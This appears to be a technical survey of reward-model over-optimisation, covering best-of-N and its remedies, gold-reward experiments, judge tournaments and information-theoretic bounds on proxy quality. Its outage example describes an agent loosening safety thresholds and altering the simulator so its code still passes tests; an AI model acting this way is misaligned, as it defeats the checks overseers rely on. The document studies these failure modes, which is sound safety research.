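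Suppose one response in 10,000 is worth 10,000 points and all the others are worth between 0 and 1. A comparator that returns one of the rare responses 1% of the time gains about 100 points, but its win rate rises by only about half a percentage point. A selector can therefore ignore the rare responses if the goal is a high win rate, but must search for them if the goal is a high expected value. Best-of-N can do this only by raising N, which exposes all its other choices to more proxy error.

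A low disagreement rate therefore does not limit the loss in expected value. Sriraman and Block prove that if true values have no upper limit, this loss can be arbitrarily large even when η and the coverage term are close to zero. The conflict disappears when answers are simply right or wrong, because the win rate is then one half plus half the gain in the probability of a right answer.

They prefer win rate partly because comparisons show only which response is better, so it is unclear whether a true numerical value exists. This argument is too strong if the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, since the error rate then depends on the size of the difference. But very large differences are almost impossible to measure this way, because the judge errs only about once in 22,000 comparisons when two responses differ by 10β and once in 485 million when they differ by 20β. Comparisons therefore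 provide the least information about the exceptional responses on which the two verdicts depend.

Using win rate to choose everyday replies probably loses little. But someone looking for one outstanding idea among thousands should care about expected value, and can't rely on the more favourable result for win rate.

### Drawing at random from the top candidates

Sriraman and Block propose a simple change to best-of-N. The selector draws N candidates, keeps the top 1/L of them by proxy score (rounding up to a whole number), and returns one of these at random. With N = 1,600 and L = 16, it picks at random from the top 100. If N is no larger than L, this is ordinary best-of-N.

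However large N becomes, the selector approaches a policy that gives no response more than L times its base probability. Up to a constant factor, its shortfall in win rate is at most

E(L) + Lη + 1/N

The disagreement rate now has the fixed multiplier L instead of N, so the loss stops growing.

For the proxy fooled by one response in 1,000, L = 100 gives a gain of about 2.4σ with either 1,000 candidates or a million, while best-of-N never gains more than 2.28σ. Roughly a tenth of the responses the selector returns at L = 100 are ones that fool the proxy, and the rest are very good. However, L needs tuning just as N did, because with L = 1,000 and a very large N, almost all the responses returned are ones that fool the proxy.

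This method and χ² regularisation serve different goals. Sriraman and Block construct cases in which the χ² method's shortfall in win rate, even with the best penalty strength, is any chosen multiple of their own method's shortfall. Their guarantee covers only win rate, so it doesn't show which method is better for expected value.

### Lowering the scores of unusual responses

Both methods treat responses with the same score alike. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead lowers the scores of responses that appear to be out of distribution for the reward model. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where pessimistic methods avoid actions whose value is uncertain.

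The method adds a second, smaller network, the predictor. Developers generate ordinary responses from the base policy and run them through the frozen reward model. They then train the predictor to reproduce the reward model's activations at one of its layers. This requires prompts but no human labels. The predictor should be accurate on responses like those it saw in training and less accurate on unusual ones. The selector draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest

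proxy score − k × squared prediction error

where k sets the strength of the penalty.

If the penalty caught every response that fools the proxy and left the order of the others unchanged, best-of-1,000 would gain 3.24σ instead of 1.19σ in the earlier example. Limiting the selector's divergence cannot achieve this, because it does not distinguish responses that fool the proxy from good ones with similar scores.

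The method depends on proxy errors being unusual. A reward model's bias towards long responses is a familiar error, so the predictor is unlikely to flag it. The method may also wrongly penalise an excellent response because it is unusual. Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats best-of-N by an amount that grows at least as fast as √(ln N), and that its loss relative to the best candidate becomes a negligible fraction of that candidate's value. The proof assumes a linear true value and suitable conditions on the reward model and both networks, so it is mainly evidence that the idea can work.

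### Tuning a softer choice

Khalaf and colleagues tune soft best-of-N to avoid a downturn. This method draws N candidates and returns one at random, with probability proportional to exp(κ × score). At κ = 0, all candidates are equally likely to be chosen, and for very large κ the method almost always returns the one with the highest score.

Their tuning procedure, HedgeTune, needs a sample of responses with both proxy scores and true values. The true values could come from a better but more expensive judge. It converts the scores to quantiles and searches for the κ at which the average true value stops rising. Increasing κ moves probability from lower-scoring to higher-scoring candidates. This helps as long as higher scores go with higher true values among the candidates the selector is likely to return. The best κ is where the average covariance between score and true value, weighted by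 the selection probabilities, reaches zero.

The same procedure can tune N in ordinary best-of-N. With v(u) again the true value at score quantile u, the condition is

∫ v(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0

If v has more than one turning point, either condition can hold at several settings, some of which may be minima, so the selector has to compare them.

When N is large and the scores are quantiles, soft selection with strength κ behaves almost like best-of-N with about κ candidates. For the proxy fooled by one response in 1,000, tuning κ therefore gains about 2.28σ, the same as ordinary best-of-N with about 130 candidates. The tuning sample must include enough of the highest-scoring responses to reveal the drop in v. A sample of 500 responses would miss the flaw entirely about 61% of the time, and tuning would then set κ too high.

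## Do the bounds describe what happens with language models?

In experiments with language models, the gain from selection flattens out as the divergence grows and as developers collect more comparisons, much as the bounds suggest. The bounds are less convincing as an explanation, because the gains in the main experiment on the number of comparisons arise in a way that the theory rules out.

### Gold scores in place of true values

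Testing the bounds requires the true value of thousands of responses, which human annotators can't realistically supply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaces the annotators with a fixed "gold" reward model and treats its score, the gold reward, as the true value. The gold model labels pairs of responses, a proxy model learns from the labels, and the gold model then scores the responses the proxy selects.

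The gold reward first rose like the square root of the divergence K and then fell. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues described the whole curve as

gain = r√K − sK

where r sets the initial rise and s the later decline. The gain peaks at √K = r/(2s). The rise agrees with the ceiling σ√(2K), which permits the decline but doesn't predict it. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data, but, as Aouad and colleagues point out, they found no clean law for how it affects the two coefficients.

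### A test of the limit on comparisons

Aouad and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment to test their upper bound, under which the gain grows no faster than the square root of ln M. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters. The proxies are Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each adapted to output a single score.

The training data came from 1,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, about a third of them on coding. For each prompt, a separate Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses, which the researchers paired into 300 comparisons, for a total of 300,000. The exact labels always favor the response with the higher gold score. The researchers drew the noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the exact labels. If gold scores are roughly normal, this implies a noise scale β of about 1.5σ, so a noisy label is wrong about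 a third of the time even when the two responses are a standard deviation apart.

They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using both best-of-N with N up to 8,192 (a divergence of 8.0 nats) and exponential tilting by the proxy score. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold gain at any setting. They fitted four curves to these peaks at ten values of M between 600 and 300,000. Each curve is a constant plus a multiple of one function of M.

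The table gives R², the share of the variation in the peaks that a curve accounts for.

| Proxy, labels, method | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, exact, tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B, noisy, tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
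| 1.7B, noisy, tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

With exact labels, √(ln M) also reaches 0.989 for the 1.7B proxy under both methods and 0.972 for the 4B proxy under best-of-N.

### What the fits can distinguish

The results clearly rule out growth like M or √M, so each doubling of the data adds little. On the fitted √(ln M) curve, going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds only about a tenth of the rise between 600 and 300,000.

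The evidence for √(ln M) over ln M is much weaker. For the 0.6B proxy with exact labels, a paired test shows no difference between them (p = 1.000 for both methods). With noisy labels, ln M fits slightly better, but not significantly. √(ln M) fits significantly better under both methods only for the two larger proxies with exact labels.

The experiment could hardly have distinguished √(ln M) from ln M, because each is nearly a linear function of the other over the range tested. At ten values of M spaced as in the experiment, a straight-line function of one accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the other. If both curves are scaled to agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ between those points by at most about 4% of the total rise. Even if the experiment were extended to 300 million comparisons, √(ln M) would predict a rise from 600 that is 1.85 times the rise between 600 and 300,000,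 and ln M would predict 2.11 times.

A flatter curve than either might fit better still. In the 4B row, R² improves with each step from M to √M to ln M to √(ln M), and each of these curves flattens sooner than the one before. Aouad and colleagues don't test anything flatter than √(ln M). An obvious candidate is a curve that levels off at a fixed limit. This experiment must have such a limit, since even a perfect proxy can't return anything better than the best of 8,192 candidates, which is about 3.8σ above the mean if values are normally distributed.

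The abstract reports R² values of 97% to 99%, but those for the noisy fits are between 94.7% and 96.3%. Aouad and colleagues suggest that with noise, the predicted pattern appears only after more comparisons. They may be right, but the data stop at 300,000 comparisons and so don't test this.

The number of training updates also grew with M. Each update used 600 comparisons and each proxy was trained on its data once, so the proxy with M = 600 received one update and the one with M = 300,000 received 500. Some of the rise could therefore come from longer training and not from more information. Training on a small dataset for many updates would help to separate the two, although the proxy might then overfit.

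The fits also test only part of the theorem. Because the constant and the slope are both free, the fits test the shape of the curve but not the size of the gain. Aouad and colleagues fit a law to the height of each peak but not to its position, so the fits don't test their advice to let the divergence budget grow like ln(aM), which is about the position.

### Gains the theory does not allow

In the experiment, all the test responses are to prompts the proxy was never trained on. The theory assumes independent values, so it predicts zero gain here.

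All of the measured gain therefore comes from generalisation. The proxy learned what good responses have in common and applied it to new ones. The number of compared responses can't have flattened the curve, at least not for the reason given in the proof.

A simpler explanation is that the proxy improves less with each new prompt. If proxy and gold scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, best-of-8,192 gains about 3.8ρσ, so the gain changes with M only because ρ does. As a hypothetical example, if ρ rose from 0.3 to 0.6 in proportion to ln M, the gain would rise from 1.1σ to 2.3σ along a logarithmic curve. Such slow learning would look almost identical to the theorem's limit.

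A closer test would use a fixed set of responses, vary how many of them the judge has compared, and select from that same set. It would also need responses whose values can't be predicted from one another, which is hard to arrange with real text.

The agreement between best-of-N and tilting adds less support than it seems, because both methods used the same proxy scores on the same 8,192 responses and neither retrained a language model. Tilting here means recomputing a weighted average over the pool.

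The normal distribution is another approximation. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores for four test prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. A short upper tail would make the ceiling calculated from a normal distribution somewhat too high. The flattening appears anyway, which is reassuring but also suggests that it isn't evidence of normally distributed values.

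Finally, the true value in this experiment is the gold reward model's score. If the gold model overrates long answers, a proxy that also overrates them counts as more accurate. The experiment measures how well a small reward model imitates a large one, but not the additional gap between the large one and human judgment. Aouad and colleagues suggest testing human preferences and actual policy training next.

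### Where extra candidates stopped helping

Questions with checkable answers don't need a gold model. Gui and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics questions, and in the harder MATH-500. Four reward models scored all the answers. When the reward models saw both question and answer, no curve showed a statistically supported decline up to N = 256.

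The clear failure came when the reward models received only the answers. For Tulu-3, an eight-billion-parameter reward model, the best N on MATH-500 fell from 64 to 4, and accuracy dropped by 6.0 percentage points between N = 4 and N = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8).

The missing question can't be the whole reason. When Gui and colleagues kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a fixed placeholder, the best N was 96 and the decline was too small to distinguish from zero. The unfamiliar format was probably much of the reason.

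They also analysed a public collection with 32 responses per prompt, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and code. Thirteen reward models and five sets of tasks give 65 combinations. In six of these, all on code, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was right less often than the average answer.

One of the six, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at N = 2 and lost 5.9 points by N = 32. Three others did best at N = 1, meaning no selection, and had lost 7.6, 16.5 and 17.1 points by N = 32. The smallest of these three losses was for by far the largest model, which has 340 billion parameters. Khalaf and colleagues call this pattern immediate decline. The other patterns they list are steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise.

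Gui and colleagues found that plain accuracy on pairs predicted which combinations would benefit from a lower N about as well as a measure based on the highest scores (the areas under the ROC curve were 0.97 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect). The proxies that failed were mostly poor at ordinary comparisons too, although in theory a proxy can order random pairs very well and still misjudge the best options. With so few failures, these results are a weak basis for trusting pair accuracy elsewhere.

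Results for the same reward model can also conflict. Yu and colleagues tested three small reward models on GSM8K with answers from a three-billion-parameter Llama model, and accuracy fell at large N for all three. One of them, a one-billion-parameter Skywork model, was also among the four that showed no supported decline on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 answers. The two experiments differ in their largest N (512 and 256) and in how they test for a decline, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks. But it fits Gui and colleagues' point about code that the risk depends on the pairing of language model and reward model. A worst-case bound doesn't identify which pairings are risky.

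### How much the remedies recovered

The most detailed results concern the penalty on unusual responses. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor, the small network that flags such responses, only on GSM8K, then used it on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult, mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Selection method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
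|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, best N | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Reward model, N = 512 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty, N = 512 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone, N = 512 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty more than made up for the decline. It recovered about half of the lost accuracy on MATH-500 and about 60% on BIG-Bench Hard. Its strength needed little tuning on GSM8K, where accuracy at N = 512 was between 79.8% and 81.0% for any weight from 0.6 up to using the penalty alone. A predictor trained on random features instead of the reward model's own did much worse, reaching at most 74.9%.

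The last row is odd because ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking response worked best on the two harder sets. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model favoring responses with superficial signs of quality on tasks it can't score accurately.

Formatting may explain much of it. Most BIG-Bench Hard tasks have only a handful of possible answers, so random guessing would score far above 1.7%. An accuracy that low suggests that many selected responses didn't state their answer in a form the grader could read. In the example Yu and colleagues discuss, the penalty rejects a response that ignored the required format and promotes one that followed it. Avoiding badly formatted answers is useful, but it's a narrower achievement than detecting bad reasoning.

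Another remedy, which takes fewer resources, is to lower N. Gui and colleagues used half of each dataset to decide whether and where to cap N, then measured the effect on the other half. The caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points over the 65 combinations, compared with using N = 32 throughout. Nearly all of this came from the six failing code combinations, where the gain was 9.2 points. A softer selection rule based on score ranks, tuned on the same data, gained 0.68 points overall and also 9.2 on the six. Both methods need a sample of answers already marked right or wrong.

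The χ² method has the strongest guarantee for expected value but has performed modestly in practice. Yu and colleagues report that its accuracy didn't fall as N grew, but that for most models it struggled to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Sriraman and Block agree, and add that it could need more samples where it did match best-of-N. Block co-wrote the χ² paper and both later ones, so these criticisms come partly from one of the people who developed the method. Sriraman and Block's own method draws at random from the top candidates, and they support it with proofs but no experiments. They expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice wherever a decline at large N is not a concern.

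### Tournaments between answers

A reward model gives each response one score, so a knockout tournament decided by those scores returns the same response as best-of-N. A language model that compares two responses directly and picks one is closer to the judge in the earlier bounds. It can choose differently when given the same pair again, and its preferences can form cycles.

Chen and colleagues apply the knockout tournament to language models in their work on provable scaling laws for test-time compute (the computation a model uses while answering). The model writes N candidate answers and then judges the matches itself, with several comparisons per match. Their guarantee holds only if the model sometimes produces a right answer and prefers a right answer to a wrong one more than half of the time.

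The proof follows one right answer through the draw. If it meets another right answer, a right answer advances either way. It can be lost only in a match against a wrong one, and there are at most log₂ N rounds. If p is the probability that a candidate is right and q the probability that a wrong answer wins such a match, then

P(wrong answer returned) ≤ (1 − p)^N + q log₂ N

The first term covers the case in which no candidate is right. More candidates shrink it quickly, and more comparisons per match shrink q.

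The actual result is usually much better than the bound, because several of the sampled answers tend to be right. If an answer in one round is right with probability x, an answer in the next round is right with probability x² + 2x(1 − x)(1 − q), where q is the probability that a wrong answer beats a right one in a match. Suppose that p = 0.1, N = 64 and the judge errs 30% of the time. If the majority of 25 comparisons decides each match, q is 1.75% and the bound allows a failure probability of 10.6%, while the recursion gives 0.4%. The tournament uses 1,575 comparisons and raises the probability of a right answer from 10% to 99.6%.

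If the judge always repeats its first answer, the 25 comparisons give no more information than one, and the tournament returns a right answer only 50% of the time. Drawing more candidates still helps, as long as errors on different pairs are independent. With 4,096 candidates and one comparison per match, the tournament returns a right answer 94% of the time.

### Which errors average out

A judge that reads two answers in sequence may favour the first. Suppose a Bradley-Terry judge adds a bonus of β to the first answer, and the better answer leads by 0.85β, as in the running example. The judge is then right 86% of the time if the better answer comes first and 46% if it comes second. If it comes second, repeating the comparison in the same order and taking a majority vote would make the result worse, because the judge is wrong more than half the time.

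Judging each pair in both orders removes position bias, because each answer gets the bonus for the favored position once. If the selector accepts a verdict only when both orders agree, it gets one 47% of the time, and that verdict is right 85% of the time.

Cycles are harder to cancel. If three drafts form a consistent cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), whichever one sits out the first match of a knockout wins. For questions with a right answer, a cycle among wrong answers does no harm as long as one right answer beats them all. For essays or advice, the winner may depend on how the drafts are paired.

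The most serious errors are tied to a particular answer and recur in every comparison that includes it. The placeholder experiment by Gui and colleagues gives some idea of how much a judge relies on the answer alone. A four-billion-parameter Skywork reward model ranked right MATH-500 answers above wrong ones 81.2% of the time with the question and 79.2% without it. When the researchers paired the answers with unrelated questions, the model still ranked them correctly 63.9% of the time.

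The reward model's scores therefore depended partly on features of the answer unrelated to the question. Such features help predict whether a typical answer is correct, but they were of almost no use among the highest-scoring answers. When answers were scored with unrelated questions, the top 1% were correct only half a percentage point more often than average.

Errors of this kind recur from pair to pair, so they violate even the persistent-error model. In the example from Yu and colleagues, a long, wrong solution to a word problem scored higher than 99.8% of all the scored responses. If a judge erred independently on 30% of pairs, a wrong answer would beat 20 right ones in a row about once in 29 billion attempts, but this would be common with a judge that is misled by long working.

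A tournament cannot correct for a wrong answer that the judge always prefers. Suppose 10% of candidates are right and 1% are misleading in this way. Even if the judge orders every other pair correctly, and so gets 98.9% of right-wrong pairs right, a 64-candidate tournament will return a misleading answer 47% of the time. With 1,024 candidates it will almost always return one, however often the judge repeats each match.

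## How much information must a proxy carry before it can be optimised without limit?

Lowering N or limiting the divergence protects against a flawed proxy by making the selector search less. Without such a limit, the proxy itself has to be good enough, and in one model this takes millions of bits of information about the true values.

The model comes from a March 2026 paper by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy. Their later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), revises their account of what counts as a catastrophe.

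The March paper is about agents, systems that act in the world. An option is now an outcome, meaning a whole course of events, and the agent brings it about by following a policy, here a rule for choosing actions. In one example, an agent that has to reduce the number of outages loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. A designer who notices this can rule it out, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

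### Two baselines

The paper compares the agent with two baselines. The contemporary value is the average true value of the best policy someone could choose without any information about the true values or the environment. The primordial value is what a capable agent achieves when it knows the environment and fully optimises an objective unrelated to the true values.

Suppose an agent can bring about 1,000 outcomes, of which 10 are safe (value 1) and 990 are not (value 0). It has a million policies. Most leave the world roughly as it is, so 900,000 lead to the 10 safe outcomes and 100,000 to the other 990. A policy picked at random is safe 90% of the time, so the contemporary value is 0.9. An agent with an irrelevant objective picks a policy that leads to whichever outcome scores highest on that objective. This outcome is safe only 1% of the time, so the primordial value is 0.01.

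The safety threshold T is the lowest average value the designer will accept, and it lies between the two baselines. At T = 0.5, the designer would accept random behaviour but not competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

### The lower bound

The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Let α be the largest attainability of any outcome and B the primordial value. If a fully optimising agent is to reach an average value of at least T, then

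mutual information between true values and proxy ≥ KL(T‖B) / α

KL(T‖B) is the divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities T and B. For T = 0.5 and B = 0.01 it is 2.33 bits, so with α at one in a million the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits.

(This version assumes that no value is below zero. The paper's main theorem also allows negative values, and adds half a standard deviation to B to cover them. In this example that lowers the bound to about 1.1 million bits.)

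The paper explains the proof with a simple case. Each outcome is safe with probability B, independently of the others. The outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and only one group, also chosen at random, is attainable. The designer has to fix the proxy before anyone knows which group is attainable. The agent then learns which group it is and picks the outcome in it with the highest proxy score.

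Now consider the pick the agent would make in each group:

1. Without any information, a pick is safe with probability B. If the proxy raises this to V in some group, the pick carries at least KL(V‖B) bits about the values in that group.
2. The values in different groups are independent, so information about one group says nothing about another, and the bits add up.
3. KL divergence is convex, so for a given average V the total is smallest when every group has the same V. The total is therefore at least a million times KL(V‖B).

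The designer has to prepare for every group, even though only one will matter. The general proof replaces the groups with a limit on outcome probabilities. Averaged over environments, the agent cannot bring about any single outcome with probability above α, so its results are spread over at least 1/α outcomes.

In the simple case, the bound is within a factor of two of what a straightforward plan needs. Suppose the proxy gives its top scores to a list of known safe outcomes, and the agent takes the first one it can attain. A list of 683,000 outcomes gives an average value of 0.5. One outcome in a hundred is safe, so each entry carries log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, and the whole list carries 4.5 million bits.

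### From bits to comparisons

The March paper does not convert its bound into a number of comparisons, but the conversion is short. If the proxy's information about the true values comes only from comparisons, each answer adds at most 1 − H(e) bits, the judge's capacity. The table gives the minimum number of comparisons for α = one in a million and B = 0.01.

| Average value required | Error-free comparisons (also bits) | e = 0.3 | e = 0.45 |
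|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 million | 1.8 million | 29 million |
| 0.5 | 2.3 million | 20 million | 320 million |
| 0.9 | 5.5 million | 46 million | 760 million |

The last row shows what is needed just to match random behaviour in the example. The largest dataset of Aouad and colleagues has 300,000 comparisons. With that many error-free comparisons, full optimisation could reach an average value of at most 0.125. At e = 0.3, the limit is about 0.04.

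These minimums are probably far too low, for the same reason that counting bits failed for finding the best of n options. If 1% of outcomes are safe, about 98% of random pairs contain two unsafe outcomes or two safe ones. If the judge decides those pairs by coin toss and makes no other errors, comparing two new outcomes supplies only 0.02 bits. At that rate, collecting 2.3 million bits would take nearly 120 million comparisons.

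However, comparisons are not a reward model's only source of information. Developers usually build one from a language model that has already learned a lot from text about what people want, and this counts towards the total. The model also has enough storage. At 16 bits per parameter, even a model with 0.6 billion parameters stores almost 10 billion bits, though most of them have nothing to do with human preferences. So the whole training process may be able to supply 2.3 million bits, even though that would be hard to get from annotators alone. The March paper's claim that its results apply to any objective from current industrial pipelines therefore depends on attainability being very low.

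### Why one model predicts a plateau and the other a catastrophe

Aouad and colleagues describe their set-up as close to this one. Their admissible share works much like attainability, since in both models most of what the selector learns is about options that turn out to be unavailable. They also separate the divergence budget from the amount of preference data, which the March paper does not do. In their model, however, over-optimising a proxy based on the posterior mean leads only to a plateau.

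The models give different results when the proxy carries no information. Aouad and colleagues assume a base policy whose choice is independent of the values. Common and rare responses are then equally good on average, so selecting with a useless proxy still gives the average value μ. In the March paper, ordinary behaviour produces better outcomes than the rest, so a search that reaches unusual outcomes tends to make things worse.

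The example with 1,000 outcomes shows how this happens. Suppose the proxy gives every outcome a random score, and the selector draws N policies at random and follows the one whose outcome scores highest. The chosen outcome is safe 90% of the time at N = 1, 87% at N = 10, 51% at N = 100 and 10% at N = 1,000. Safety falls even though the proxy has no bias towards unsafe outcomes, because drawing the same ten safe outcomes repeatedly adds no new scores, while almost every draw of an unsafe outcome adds a new score that could be the highest.

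Using the posterior mean as the proxy does not prevent this decline. The March paper's proof begins by replacing the proxy with the expected true value given the proxy, which can only help, and the lower bound still applies. But this expected value leaves out the useful evidence that ordinary behaviour leads to some outcomes much more often than to others. An agent that treated this as a sign of what people value would be less willing to move away from familiar outcomes.

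Language models seem closer to the March paper on this point. Their common responses are much better than random strings of tokens, so the base policy is not independent of the values. But best-of-N draws only from responses the model produces, and for ordinary N it may never reach text strange enough for this dependence to matter.

### Accuracy in place of information

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) reach a similarly bleak result by measuring how often the proxy is wrong. They consider a finite set of world states with values between 0 and 1. A proxy passes the designer's test if it gives the wrong value to at most a fraction β of the states. They call a proxy catastrophic if unlimited optimisation of it always leads to the worst possible true value.

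If no state has the perfect value of 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test as soon as β allows a single wrong state. In the paper's example, an agent controls two railway switches. The four settings have true values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains crash. If a proxy gets the first three right but gives the crash a value of 1, an agent that fully optimises it will cause the crash. If some states are perfect, the test can allow somewhat more error, because a catastrophic proxy must then misjudge all of them as well as the worst state.

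This shows that a very accurate proxy can be catastrophic, not that it is likely to be. A single mistake at a random state would usually do less damage, because catastrophe requires the mistake to rank the worst state above all the others. The March paper's bound is stronger in this respect because it concerns average performance, so a designer with too little information cannot rely on good luck.

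Marklund and colleagues also object to using the worst possible outcome as the standard. They argue that a misaligned agent usually does harm as a by-product of pursuing some other goal, not out of malice. In Minecraft, randomly rearranging the blocks would destroy a player's city but would almost certainly not produce the giant spider-shaped buildings the player dreads most.

### What limited optimisation can do

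The March paper also proves that a proxy with hardly any information can be useful if the agent optimises it only slightly. Start with the uninformed policies that have the highest expected value, all equally likely, and multiply the probability of each by exp(λ × its average proxy score), where λ sets the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0, the average true value changes at the rate

covariance between proxy score and true value across these policies

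If the proxy is η times the true value plus independent noise, its average covariance with the true value is η times the variance of the true value, because the noise contributes nothing on average. This covariance is positive for any η above zero, unless the policies are all equally good. A little optimisation pressure therefore always helps with such a proxy, even when η is small enough to bring the proxy's information about the true value below any chosen limit.

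The theorem guarantees little improvement. If the policies are safe 90% of the time, the variance is 0.09, and with η = 0.01 the average value initially rises by only 0.0009 per unit of λ. The theorem also shows only that some helpful proxy exists. If a proxy's covariance with the true value is negative, even slight optimisation pressure lowers the average value.

A divergence budget gives a firmer guarantee in this example. To lower the chance of a safe outcome from 90% to 50%, a selector must diverge from random behaviour by at least KL(0.5‖0.9) = 0.51 nats. A budget of 0.5 nats therefore keeps the average value above the threshold, however bad the proxy is. Fully optimising the irrelevant objective produces a divergence of about 9 nats.

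However, a small budget also makes rare, excellent outcomes unreachable. The March paper acknowledges this and calls for ways to reduce risk without giving up capability.

Cross and colleagues likewise favour designs that limit optimisation. One is the quantilizer, which picks at random from a fixed top fraction of actions, as Sriraman and Block's selector does with candidates.

### How much depends on independent values

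Like the model of Aouad and colleagues, the lower bound assumes that the values of different options are independent. This assumption can fail when options are similar. For example, someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will also dislike one on Tuesday.

A second theorem in the March paper addresses this by sorting outcomes into known cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same value, and values are independent across cells. The bound keeps its form, but α becomes the attainability of the most attainable cell, where a cell's attainability is the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in it. The paper argues that similar outcomes are about equally attainable. If the agent can reach either all of a cell's outcomes or none, the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the bound does not change.

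The size of the bound depends mostly on that assumption. If a cell instead contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a million, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time. The bound then falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits.

Real cases probably lie between these extremes. If two outcomes differ only in the wording of a log file, the agent may well be able to achieve one but not the other. If every outcome in a cell depends on a supplier who refuses to cooperate, the agent can achieve none of them. The March paper does not measure attainability, so the size of the bound in practice is unknown.

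The theorem counts only the information needed to find some safe outcome, which is 6.6 bits if 1% of outcomes are safe. The paper's discussion of a coding agent makes the requirement look larger, suggesting that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. For the theorem's requirement to reach a terabyte, the share of safe outcomes would have to be about 2 to the power of minus eight trillion. It could be that small if almost all outcomes are gibberish, but then a short rule excluding gibberish would rule out most unsafe outcomes, and no such rule can exist if the outcomes' values are independent.

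### Changing the lower baseline

An early version of the March paper defined its lower baseline as the value a fully competent agent achieves when it pursues a goal unrelated to human preferences. Marklund and colleagues now consider that definition problematic because it depends on non-obvious facts about the environment. Their new definition uses the value if nobody deploys the agent (the baseline value) and the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences (the orthogonal value). Performance is η-catastrophic, with η now a number between 0 and 1, if it has fallen at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value.

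In the gridworld example, a person gradually moves towards a favourite square on a 48 × 48 grid. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

The new definition makes little difference to the lower bound. If the values of outcomes are independent and identically distributed, anything chosen without information about them has the same average value, whether a capable agent or a simple random process chose it. The definitions can give different results when values are related, and the bound is also least certain in that case.

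### Asking after the agent has explored

The designer in the March paper has to fix the objective before the agent learns anything about its environment. The paper acknowledges that this is a poor way to build an agent. It suggests letting the designer give feedback while watching the agent act, and letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of and infer preferences from the environment. Its theorems do not cover these arrangements.

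In the simple case, the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits if the agent asks after it knows which group is attainable, because it then needs information about that group only. A designer who examines 69 attainable outcomes has an even chance of finding at least one that is safe. A selector gains the same advantage by waiting for the prompt before it makes its comparisons.

It works only if people can recognise a safe outcome before it happens. In the outage example, the agent has altered the simulator the designer would use to check the agent's work, so asking more questions might produce more wrong answers.

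The theorems also assume an agent that explicitly maximises its objective. Developers often stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters. According to the March paper, such a model does not explicitly optimise anything once deployed, though some researchers worry that it may behave as if it did. It is an open question whether the lower bound applies to such a model.
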